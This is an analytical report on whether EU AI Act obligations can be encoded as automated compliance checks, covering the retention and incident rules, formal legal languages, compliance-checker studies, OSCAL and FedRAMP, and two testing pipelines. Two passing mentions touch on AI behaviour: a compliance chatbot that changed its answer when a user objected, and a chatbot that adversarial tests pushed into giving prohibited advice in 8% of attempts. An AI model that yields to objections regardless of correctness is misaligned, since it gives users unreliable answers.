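Articles 18, 49, 51 and 73 also look promising for automation, but the "applies from" field needs care for registration (Article 49) and incident reporting (Article 73). Both formally apply from 2 August 2026, but like the other high-risk duties they have no practical effect yet, so a rule with that date would report failures more than a year too early.

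Article 73 sets time limits for reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report:

- within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- within ten days if a person has died
- within 15 days for other serious incidents

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report "immediately" once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A provider that establishes the link on day 3 and reports on day 14 has met the 15-day limit but may still have broken the law. The time limits run from the date the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. The evidence for that date will usually come from the company itself.

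The rule must also identify who receives the report, normally the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If the exact place is unknown, draft Commission guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* uses the deployer's business location. Since the amendment, reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to the AI Office instead. The *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, includes a self-assessment questionnaire that would translate easily into OCIL questions. The guide uses the Act's June 2024 text, however, so the AI Office would first have to be added as a recipient.

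Document retention has a simpler rule. Providers must keep five kinds of document available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the EU declaration of conformity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. A program can confirm that the files exist and that nobody has scheduled them for deletion, but it can't confirm that they will be kept for the full ten years. Article 18 leaves member states to decide what happens if the provider goes bankrupt. If the provider sells copies of the same system for several years, someone must also decide whether the ten years start with the first unit sold or the last. The amendment's recitals count from the first unit for the exemption of older systems, but they limit that reading to the exemption. For documents, counting from the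 last unit would be safer.

Article 49 requires a system to be registered in a database before it goes on the market, so a program could check that the registration date is earlier than the market date. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows that the duty covers most Annex III systems, including those that the provider has concluded are not high-risk. Critical infrastructure systems are an exception and are registered in national databases, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database. The check can only examine systems that a company has listed, so it would miss one that nobody recognised as belonging to Annex III. It also needs to use the current form for systems that the provider considers not high-risk. Two fields have been deleted from that form, and a check that still looked for them would reject a complete registration.

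The training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51 creates a presumption, not a pass or a fail. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model below the threshold can still pose systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it (European Commission, *Article 51*). The check should therefore return "presumed" or "not presumed", never "no systemic risk". The Commission can also change the threshold, so the rule should store it as a named value with a date.

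Providers must also notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The recital's reason is that developers plan training and allocate computing power well in advance, which suggests that a check should look at the training plan as well as the final compute total.

### Controls and tests

Most duties contain no number to compare a system against. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts ways of verifying them by method and target. The method is either a control, meaning governance, documents and procedures that a developer puts in place before deployment, or a test, meaning an examination of how the system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For example, confirming that a human operator can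 override the system is a control on processes and product, while checking whether a model's confidence scores match its performance is a test of the model.

They group the requirements under eleven headings, seven from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and four from duties in the Act, such as risk management and record-keeping. Under these headings they list 66 methods, of which only about a fifth are tests. Even for some of the tests, a compliance tool would receive paperwork. One is to determine whether the developer has deliberately introduced faults to see how the system handles them, and a reviewer could answer that from a report alone.

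This classification doesn't show which checks a program could run. Buscemi and colleagues class encryption as a test and role-based access as a control, but a scanner can inspect the settings for both. A rule file would need a separate field to mark whether each check can be automated, as CIS does with its "Automated" and "Manual" labels.

Their framework is also less precise than a rule. Its entry on retention calls for policies that keep only necessary records, but omits the Act's retention periods of six months and ten years, and the accompanying text places log retention in Article 18 instead of Article 19. Another entry cites Article 50(1) as the source for letting users give or withhold consent, although that paragraph only requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Asking for consent may be good practice, but a company that doesn't ask has not broken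 Article 50(1). Separate fields for legal sources and good practice would prevent this confusion.

Buscemi and colleagues try the framework on a system that detects cyberattacks inside cars, which they are studying with a Swedish manufacturer. These entries are more concrete. For human fallback, low-confidence detections trigger alerts that a person must verify. For robustness, the team attacked the system with manipulated timing messages. It is doubtful that the Act imposes all these duties on the system, because EU vehicle-approval laws are in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk systems in products under those laws. Buscemi and colleagues present their work as a starting point that needs adapting to each field, and they accept that any mapping from law to technical methods involves judgement.

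### Formal languages and vocabularies

The log rule above is structured text with a small program attached. Researchers have developed more formal ways to write laws, starting with deontic logic, the logic of what people must, may and must not do. It has three basic operators: O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. They are related, because forbidding an action means requiring people not to do it, and permitting it means that they have no duty to refrain:

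F(a) = O(not a)

P(a) = not O(not a)

The AI Act contains obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Deployers must keep logs. Providers may send an incomplete incident report first and a full one later. Public authorities must not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. A pass-or-fail rule has no obvious way to express the permission. A programmer could mistakenly encode it as a requirement, which would fail every provider that sent one complete report straight away.

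LegalRuleML, a standard from the industry body OASIS, is an XML format for legal rules that includes these operators. It can also record when a rule is in force, who encoded it, and which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In the log check, the exception for other laws depends on the order of the lines, so a programmer who rearranged them could remove it by accident. A LegalRuleML version would explicitly mark the exception as overriding the six-month rule. The format can also hold competing interpretations of the same provision, which would be useful for a phrase like "under their control". LegalRuleML only represents rules, so a company would still need other software to apply them.

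In the DAPRECO knowledge base, Livio Robaldo and colleagues encoded provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in LegalRuleML, taking the legal concepts from PrOnto, an existing privacy vocabulary. Besides obligations and permissions, the knowledge base contains constitutive rules, which define when one thing counts as another. A constitutive rule for the AI Act could specify that anyone who can set a log store's deletion period controls its logs. The rules for Articles 19 and 26 could both refer to it, so if a court disagreed with that definition, only one entry would need correcting.

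All of these describe the law, but a check also needs machine-readable facts about the AI system. AI Cards, a framework by Golpayegani and colleagues (2024), describes a system's intended use, technical details and risk management in a structured form, with one version for people and another for machines. If one supplier writes "recruitment" and another writes "talent screening", software can use a shared vocabulary to recognise that both mean a use in employment. Buscemi and colleagues suggest a similar vocabulary for the checks themselves, which would link each provision to its controls and tests.

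For one duty like Article 26(6), a plain rule file with good comments is probably enough. The formal languages become more useful when hundreds of rules share terms or override each other. But these languages are harder for lawyers to read, so encoding mistakes may be harder to find.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

A formal language can record an interpretation precisely, but people have to choose the interpretation first. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how much those choices can differ. Two of them presented the paper at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They chose speeding because it looks easy to automate. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a driver who exceeds the limit is liable whatever the reason, so a program seems to need only the speed and the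 limit.

Researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to automate the enforcement of the speed limits. The programs all used the same journey, but they issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Much depended on how a programmer counted speeding offences. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers describe some of the choices. A programmer could treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a continuous run as one, and could also make the penalty depend on how long the driver was speeding. A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces these questions because they usually have only one reading.

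One group of programmers received a more detailed specification that had been through legal review. Their results varied less but still did not all agree. The programmers had no legal training, so lawyers and engineers working together might do better. But the programmers were working with a numerical speed limit and good data, which most of the AI Act does not offer.

A specification for the log rule would also have to settle whether six months means 180 days or six calendar months, whether being able to download logs counts as control, and whether a company with three faulty log stores has failed once or three times.

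## Can software decide which obligations apply to a system?

A scanner can work out which rules apply to a computer before it tests any settings, because it can read the operating system's name and version. AI systems have no comparable label. The AI Act's duties depend on what the provider says a system is for, who uses it and what has changed since it went on sale, so two companies with identical copies of a program can have different duties.

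A mistake at this stage also does more damage than a mistake in one check. If someone wrongly records a hiring tool as not high-risk, every high-risk rule returns "notapplicable" and is left out of the score. The tool could then score 100% on the few rules that remain.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose an employer in Belgium buys a CV-screening tool in March 2028. The vendor first sold it that January, too late for the exemption for older systems. The tool scores each applicant and sorts the applications by score. In September, the employer retrains the tool on its own hiring records.

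The table puts the questions in an order that a program could follow, using the amended articles in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| Question | Answer for the CV tool | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? (Article 3) | Yes, it learned from data how to score CVs | Legal judgement, easy here |
| Does the Act reach the parties? (Article 2) | Yes, the employer is in Belgium | Fact lookup |
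| Does an exclusion apply, such as military use or pure research? (Article 2) | No | Fact lookup here, sometimes judgement |
| Who is the provider and who is the deployer? (Article 3) | The vendor and the employer | Fact lookup |
| Is the practice prohibited? (Article 5) | No, but inferring emotions from video interviews might be | Legal judgement |
| What is the intended purpose? (Article 3) | Ranking job applicants | Legal judgement, from documents |
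| Is that a high-risk use? (Article 6 and Annex III) | Yes, employment | Legal judgement, easy here |
| Does an exception apply? (Article 6(3)) | No, the tool profiles applicants | Legal judgement |
| Has a later change created a new provider? (Article 25) | Not in March, probably in September | Legal judgement |

A program could look up where the employer is and whose name is on the product. A person has to answer most of the other questions, though some take only a minute.

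The order of the checks also matters. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency duties in Article 50. A program that stopped as soon as it found an open-source licence would wrongly exempt an open-source CV screener, which is high-risk.

### Intended purpose and the exceptions

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Software can collect these documents, but they may contradict each other. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if the vendor's marketing promotes high-risk uses, even if its terms of service exclude them. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, as many chatbot companies do, the intended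 purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently rules them out.

A vendor could change its system's classification by publishing a new advert, and a scanner that inspected the software before and after would find no difference.

These guidelines are not binding. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* dates the draft to 19 May 2026, and the compliance software company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

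The CV tool falls under Annex III, which covers tools that analyse and filter job applications, including CV screening, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment. A program that only converted CVs to a common layout might qualify. But a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not "preparatory" under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The exemption also never covers profiling, which roughly means evaluating people by automated processing of their personal data and almost certainly includes scoring job applicants.

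Leaving the final decision to a recruiter doesn't necessarily change this. A tool can be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions that a human makes (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that a tool may remain high-risk where decision-makers systematically rely on its rankings or scores. But providers have to classify a system before selling it, when they may not know how much recruiters will rely on the scores.

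### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

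Of the changes that can make a company the provider of a high-risk system, rebranding is the easiest for software to detect. An employer could also become the provider by changing a system's purpose, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank CVs after the vendor had properly excluded that use. If the vendor had not excluded it, the chatbot may already have been high-risk, with the vendor as its provider.

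Retraining the CV tool may be a substantial modification. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.

The first part is close to a lookup if the employer can see the vendor's assessment. If the vendor planned for customers to retrain the tool within stated limits, and the employer stayed within them, the employer is still only a deployer. If the vendor assessed only the original model, somebody has to judge how the retraining changed it. New training data directly affects compliance with the data requirements in Article 10, and past hiring decisions may well be biased, so the employer has probably become a provider.

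A program can detect that two model files differ, but the same difference could be a planned update or a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change. When it came out in June, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

The change of role gives the employer the provider's duties, including the technical documentation, the quality management system and the conformity assessment. The employer also keeps its duties as a deployer because it still uses the tool. The vendor stops being the provider of the modified system but remains the provider of the copies it sold to everyone else. It must also help the employer by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical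 access. Vendors can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change their system into a high-risk one, but that exception doesn't seem to fit a tool that was high-risk from the start.

### What the existing compliance checkers do

Many online tools already offer to tell companies which duties apply to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. The researchers selected 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular, based on the Act's final 2024 text and able to assess a system rather than just describe the law. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, before the 2026 amendment.

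They looked for 18 articles of the Act in the tools' questions and results:

| Provision | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (5) and high-risk classification (6) | 10 each |
| Transparency (50) and systemic-risk classification (51) | 9 each |
| Provider duties (16) | 6 |
| Deployer duties (26) | 5 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
| Fundamental rights assessment (27) and registration (49) | 3 each |

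Even these figures overstate what the tools assess, because a tool can mention an article without assessing whether anyone complies with it. Six of the questionnaires choose each question based on earlier answers, and none of the six covers any of Articles 9 to 15. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tools stop where compliance requires evidence about datasets, logs and working practices. Article 25 was not among the 18 articles, so the study doesn't show whether any tool would detect that the Belgian employer had become a provider.

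The researchers wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They ran each through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. All eight tools reported a risk level and some obligations, but only four stated the user's role, and only two stated whether the product was an AI model or an AI system. Three of the questionnaires did not ask for the role, and a fourth asked but left it out of its report. An employer using one of these four could easily receive a list of the vendor's duties.

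The study gives no overall rate of correct classification. Tao and colleagues did not set a right answer for every output, because the law's application depends on detailed facts and exceptions, but they describe some errors. One questionnaire classified any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. A company with a lawful private use could continue the questionnaire only by giving an inaccurate answer. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot dropped a wrong answer after the user objected, which is worrying because it might also drop a correct answer if a user objected.

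The reports also contained a lot of hedging. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report included at least one of 213 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "likely". Averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%, and the Commission's official checker averaged 83%. Among the six scenarios, CV screening had the lowest rate, at 49%, and the research-only model had the highest, at 73%. Some hedging is right when a tool lacks facts, but Tao and colleagues found that reports often failed to separate missing facts from conditions in the law itself. They suggest that a report should name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplied it.

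The reports also gave little practical help. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 were not instructions a user could carry out. Most of those 168 did state a duty, though, which may be all a classification tool is meant to do.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the 12 tools are useful only for early orientation. None of them checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so somebody who misunderstands "biometric identification" can get a wrong result that is stated confidently. Users can also change their answers until they get the classification they want. The researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance", in which a company treats a favourable report as proof and never builds the safeguards it needs. The most popular checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so even a small share of misled users could mean many companies.

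### Combining declarations from a supply chain

The questionnaires assume that one person knows the answers, but an AI system often contains models and datasets from several suppliers. One of the four datasets behind Apple's OpenELM language model, for example, is itself a collection of 22 datasets. Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance Cards*, propose that each party fill in a structured form about its own part:

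- The provider fills in a project card for the whole system.
- Each dataset supplier fills in a data card.
- Each model supplier fills in a model card.

A program then applies if-then rules to all the cards and predicts whether the system complies. It has to read the cards together because a component's requirements depend on the project. Data that is good enough for a spam filter may be unsuitable for ranking job applicants. A provider could swap one dataset's card for another's and see at once whether the prediction changed.

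In the Belgian case, the retrained tool would need a new data card for the hiring records and a new project card naming the employer as provider. The employer would also need the vendor's cards for the original model and data. The Act helps the employer get this information by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. This duty does not cover suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the publisher of a dataset under such a licence can leave its card blank.

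The program also cannot verify that the information in a completed card is true. Marino and colleagues leave this to future work, and suggest cryptographic proofs or test results signed by the platform that ran the tests. They had not yet measured the system's accuracy.

The rules in Compliance Cards select the requirements that apply to a system, but only after somebody has worked through the legal questions and entered the answers on the project card. Those answers cover the provider's role, the system's intended purpose, any exemption and whether the system is high-risk.

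### Recording a lawyer's decision

That may be a sensible division of work. A lawyer could decide once which obligations apply, and the software could take that decision as a declared input, much as an administrator chooses a profile for a scanner. The Act already similarly requires providers that rely on an Article 6(3) exception to document their assessment before the system goes on the market. The European Union kept this duty in the 2026 amendment.

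For the Belgian employer, the record might look like this:

```
system:          CV screener, version 4.2
role:            Deployer
purpose:         Scoring and ranking job applicants
exclusions:      None
classification:  High-risk, Annex III (employment)
exception:       None, the system profiles applicants
decided by:      Company lawyer, 1 March 2028
law as at:       1 March 2028
evidence:        Saved copies of the instructions, contract
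                 and vendor's website
review if:       The model, use, branding, vendor's materials
                 or law changes
```

This answers much of the objection that software cannot make legal judgements, because the software no longer has to make them. But the record is hard to keep up to date. The retraining in September probably makes the "role" line wrong, and every check that relies on that line will then test the employer against too few duties. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that an automated inspector needs complete, current and verifiable information, including the system's intended use and whether it is open source. An inspector with out-of-date information may pass a system that no longer complies.

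A record can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component", and the law firm Abreu Advogados tells providers to recheck systems they classified under the old definition. An AI feature that only shortens waiting times for a lift may no longer count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission must review the high-risk uses in Annex III every year, and it can add or remove entries.

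Software can detect some of these events. It can compare model files, save the vendor's web pages and flag a new version of the law. It probably won't detect that the personnel department has started using the CV scores to decide promotions, so the record also needs an expiry date and a named person who must renew it.

When a trigger occurs, the software should prompt the user for a new decision and mark the affected rules "unknown" until it receives one. Under SCAP's scoring, the employer would see its score fall the day it retrained the tool, and so would have a reason to call the lawyer.

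## What have working AI Act rule pipelines shown?

Once a lawyer has decided which duties apply to an AI system, software can test the system against them. In 2026, two research teams described pipelines for this, which are series of automatic steps that run whenever developers train a model or release a new version. One team tried its pipeline on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging model, and the other on a chatbot and a marketing text generator.

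### OSCAL, NIST's format for compliance records

The first team wrote its rules in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a NIST format for the documents that surround a security check. SCAP tells a scanner how to inspect a machine. OSCAL records which controls an organisation has to meet, how it meets them and what an assessor found. NIST's *Layers and Models* lists eight types of document in three layers:

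| Layer | Document | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalogue | The full list of controls |
| Control | Profile | A selection of controls, with any changes |
| Control | Control mapping | Links between controls in different catalogues |
| Implementation | Component definition | How one product or process meets certain controls |
| Implementation | System security plan | How a whole system meets its profile |
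| Assessment | Assessment plan | What an assessor will examine, and when |
| Assessment | Assessment results | Findings and the evidence for them |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Problems that the owner still has to fix |

The documents refer to each other, so an auditor can trace a failed finding back to the original control. The mapping document also records how closely two controls match. For example, a company could record that a control in ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, "intersects with" Article 10 of the AI Act, so evidence for one would count only partly towards the other.

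OSCAL has no equivalent of OVAL, the SCAP language in which the tests are written. An assessment plan can specify that somebody will test the minimum password length in March, but a scanner cannot run that test from the plan alone. NIST intends to add support for automating assessments in OSCAL 2.0.

OSCAL can therefore hold requirements that no scanner could test, including legal ones. Iorga (2025), in *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL*, lists the GDPR and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, among the rules it could carry. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare the format to the standard shipping container, which made it much cheaper to move goods between ships, trains and lorries. However, a valid OSCAL file can still contain a badly chosen test.

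### What happened to OSCAL in FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) give FedRAMP's adoption of OSCAL as one reason for choosing the format, and write that FedRAMP mandates it for all cloud authorisations. But in a proposal from early 2026, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under its traditional process, Rev5, and that none of the submissions used OSCAL. None of the formal participants in the first pilot of its newer process, 20x, used it either.

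The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) gives some likely reasons. The foundation, an industry group that promotes the format, had heard that OSCAL was too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. People valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous. If two companies can record the same fact in different places, a tool written for one company's files may not work with the other's.

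FedRAMP proposed to require machine-readable files for Rev5 services from September 2026, with OSCAL as one approved format. Services that had not complied a year later would have lost their certification. Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of the change, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), and the programme softened the requirements and allowed more time.

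The final rules, from June 2026, require agencies to have compliance tools that can read and produce both OSCAL and JSON, a common general-purpose data format (FedRAMP (2026)). Cloud providers must instead produce JSON files that fit FedRAMP's own templates (FedRAMP (2026)). One of these files replaces the system security plan, a central OSCAL document. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) describes the replacement as a continuously maintained record of the provider's security decisions, in JSON and in a form people can read.

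The 20x rules also require providers seeking Class C certification, which is close to the old "moderate" level, to have at least two automated methods of verifying each of FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators. In November 2026, the AI company Perplexity became the first to get full Class C certification (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

OSCAL had been available since 2021, so a well-documented format was not enough to get cloud companies to use it. An AI Act version would face the same problem and start with fewer tools.

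### Sixteen extra properties for AI

A control in OSCAL has an identifier, a description and a list of properties. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties so that a program can test AI systems against the controls:

| What the properties record | Properties |
|---|---|
| What to measure, and the pass mark | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, target (system, dataset or model) |
| When and how to measure it | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window |
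| How serious a failure is, and what happens next | Severity, enforcement mode |
| Why the check exists | Links to a risk, a treatment for it, a policy and an objective |
| Why the pass mark is acceptable | Threshold justification, risk acceptance criteria, record of stakeholder consultation |

One of their rules, simplified here, tests credit data for gender bias:

```
control:        credit-data-bias
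metric:         disparate_impact
pass if:        0.8 or more
justification:  EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)
severity:       high
phase:          training
on failure:     block
risk:           R-042
treatment:      T-017
```

The justification field is very useful here. CIS gives a rationale for each recommendation, but this field records the source of the number itself. Anyone who opens the file can see that the pass mark for a European credit model comes from an American hiring guideline, and may well disagree with that choice. Under the guideline, one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's.

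The software has three layers. The policy layer holds the rules. The evidence layer has seven probes that record facts during training, such as which software libraries the code uses and fingerprints of the data and the finished model. The enforcement layer looks up each metric in a library of 104 functions, calculates it and compares the result with the threshold. Depending on the rule, a failure stops the pipeline, triggers a warning or is only logged. The developer adds a few lines around the existing training code. The software writes the results as OSCAL files.

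The rule contains the name of a metric but not the calculation, so another tool would need its own "disparate_impact" function, which might calculate the metric differently. An OVAL test, by contrast, is complete enough for different scanners to get the same answer. A tool that doesn't support the 16 new properties ignores them, including the threshold.

### The credit-scoring and medical runs

For credit scoring, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants. They ran three checks on the data before training and two on the trained model:

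| Stage | Check | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Balance between the two outcomes | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender difference | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

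Each ratio divides one group's rate of a given outcome by another group's. A value of 1 means the groups have equal rates, so 0.286 is a very large gap between age groups. As intended, the pipeline then added the failure to the list of risks and opened an item for it in the plan of action.

The team then reduced the gender gap by giving each applicant a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

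People get weights below 1 if their combination of gender and outcome is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. The trained model's gender difference was 0.012. The weights did not adjust for age, and neither of the two checks after training measured age differences. A company that relied only on those checks before release would miss the model's known age gap. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that the gap remains and would need another round of work.

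The team reports two conflicting ratios for gender. The results table gives 0.818, which passes, but the text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The team doesn't explain the difference.

These rates also probably measure the wrong outcome. The dataset has 310 women and 690 men, and it labels 300 of them as bad credit risks. Rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men give 109 women and 191 men, which is exactly 300 people. The "positive" outcome is therefore almost certainly a bad-risk label, whereas the four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes. The favourable rates are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, a ratio of about 0.90, which is well above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

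So the same dataset gives 0.79, 0.82 or 0.90, and only the last two pass. Any of the three could appear in a valid OSCAL file, because validation only checks the file's structure. An auditor would need the calculation as well as the result to find the problem.

The medical run used an existing model that marks 105 anatomical structures on CT scans. The rules measured how closely the model's outlines matched the correct ones, with separate results by age and gender, and produced 37 rows of results. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't report the scores or whether the model passed. The run shows that the software can work with a very different kind of model, but not that it can find faults in one.

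They also put this system in the wrong legal category. They cite point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives public benefits and services, but this system outlines organs on a scan. Such software would normally be high-risk under Annex I, as part of a medical device, so a rule file with the Annex III date would apply the duties eight months early.

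The paper discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the software. The team did both runs itself as demonstrations, but the code is open source, so others can repeat them. The pipeline doesn't cover the organisational duties in Articles 16 and 17, and the team had not yet tried it on language models.

### Governance-as-Code

Language models are the subject of Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*. They argue that Articles 8 to 15 fit older predictive systems better than generative ones. For example, a credit model normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, but a chatbot may not. Their pipeline has 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules:

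| When it runs | Module | Criteria | Main articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 |
| Before release | Risk registry | 8 | 9 |
| At release | Robustness testing | 9 | 15 |
| At release | Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 |
| In operation | Oversight | 7 | 14 |
| In operation | Audit logging | 7 | 12 |

The criteria are written in Rego, a language for policies that a program can enforce. Every run produces a record linked to an article of the Act, so an auditor could, for instance, ask for all the evidence on Article 14. Where the law gives no number, the company has to declare its own threshold and the reason for it.

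A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model usually can't document the data behind that model, so the data lineage module only checks that the model's provider has published a machine-readable version of the training summary that Article 53 requires. The module requires much more detail about data the company controls, such as the examples it used to adapt the model and the documents the chatbot searches.

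The oversight module sorts the system's actions by how much harm they could do. A person must approve irreversible actions before the system takes them. The system can take moderately risky but reversible actions immediately, and a person reviews them within a set time. People review a sample of the rest.

### A chatbot whose documents changed

Paul and Nandy's main case is an unnamed company's chatbot, which gives advice in a regulated field. It answers about 12,000 questions a day by searching 84,000 documents and passing the relevant ones to a language model. The company rebuilt the document index every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of hallucinations (false or invented answers) on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, or from 16 answers to about 35.

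Nobody reassessed the system. The model had not changed, so the rebuilds did not clearly count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. The company's documentation still described the system as first deployed.

The pipeline detected the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment. The comparison is reliable and takes little computation, but correcting a single spelling mistake changes the fingerprint. With weekly rebuilds, the alert would go off every week whether or not the answers had got worse. The damage showed up in the answers to the 500 questions, so a company would probably want to run those questions after every rebuild and alert people only if the error rate rose.

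The pipeline reported seven other problems with the chatbot:

| Problem | Article cited |
|---|---|
| Three changes to the chatbot's standing instructions led to no compliance review | 9 |
| The list of 14 risks omitted a reasoning ability that the model gained from extra training | 9 |
| The company didn't log the setting that makes answers vary | 10 |
| Nobody had tested for bias, and three of eight features of the answers varied with the user's apparent demographics | 10 |
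| A third of the 42,000 extra training examples had no recorded source | 11, 53 |
| Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers | 14 |
| Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks, and 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded | 15 |

These are much more useful than a single compliance score. An engineer could start fixing most of them the same day.

### How strong is the audit comparison?

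A team of lawyers and engineers also audited both systems by hand. The pipeline found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours, while the pipeline needed 18 hours of work, including 14 hours for people to review the failures it flagged.

The saving is plausible, because computers are good at collecting logs and comparing files. But Paul and Nandy do not say how long the pipeline took to set up. Its tests included 500 questions, 200 attacks and 500 bias probes for the chatbot alone, and someone has to prepare similar material for each new field, so a company with one chatbot might save very little in the first year.

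Paul and Nandy also report no false-alarm rate. This matters because a pipeline that flagged all 43 criteria on every system would find every real problem too. They report the hours of human review but not how many flags the reviewers rejected, so the false-alarm rate can't be worked out from those hours.

Twelve findings are also too few to show that the pipeline rarely misses anything. Even if they were a random sample of all such problems, a tool that missed 22% of them would have about a 5% chance of finding all 12. The findings come from only two systems. Paul and Nandy acknowledge the small number and call for tests in healthcare, law enforcement and education.

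The comparison can't reveal problems that both the auditors and the pipeline missed. Paul and Nandy describe the pipeline's coverage of Articles 8 to 15 as "43/43", but 43 is the number of criteria they wrote. They don't count the obligations in those articles, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of the law.

The findings also depend on the researchers' reading of the Act, as they acknowledge. They file the unlogged setting under Article 10, on data governance, although Article 12, on logging, seems a better fit. They classify the chatbot as high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but they never describe it as doing this. If it only answers questions about financial products, for example, most of the eight findings would be good advice rather than breaches.

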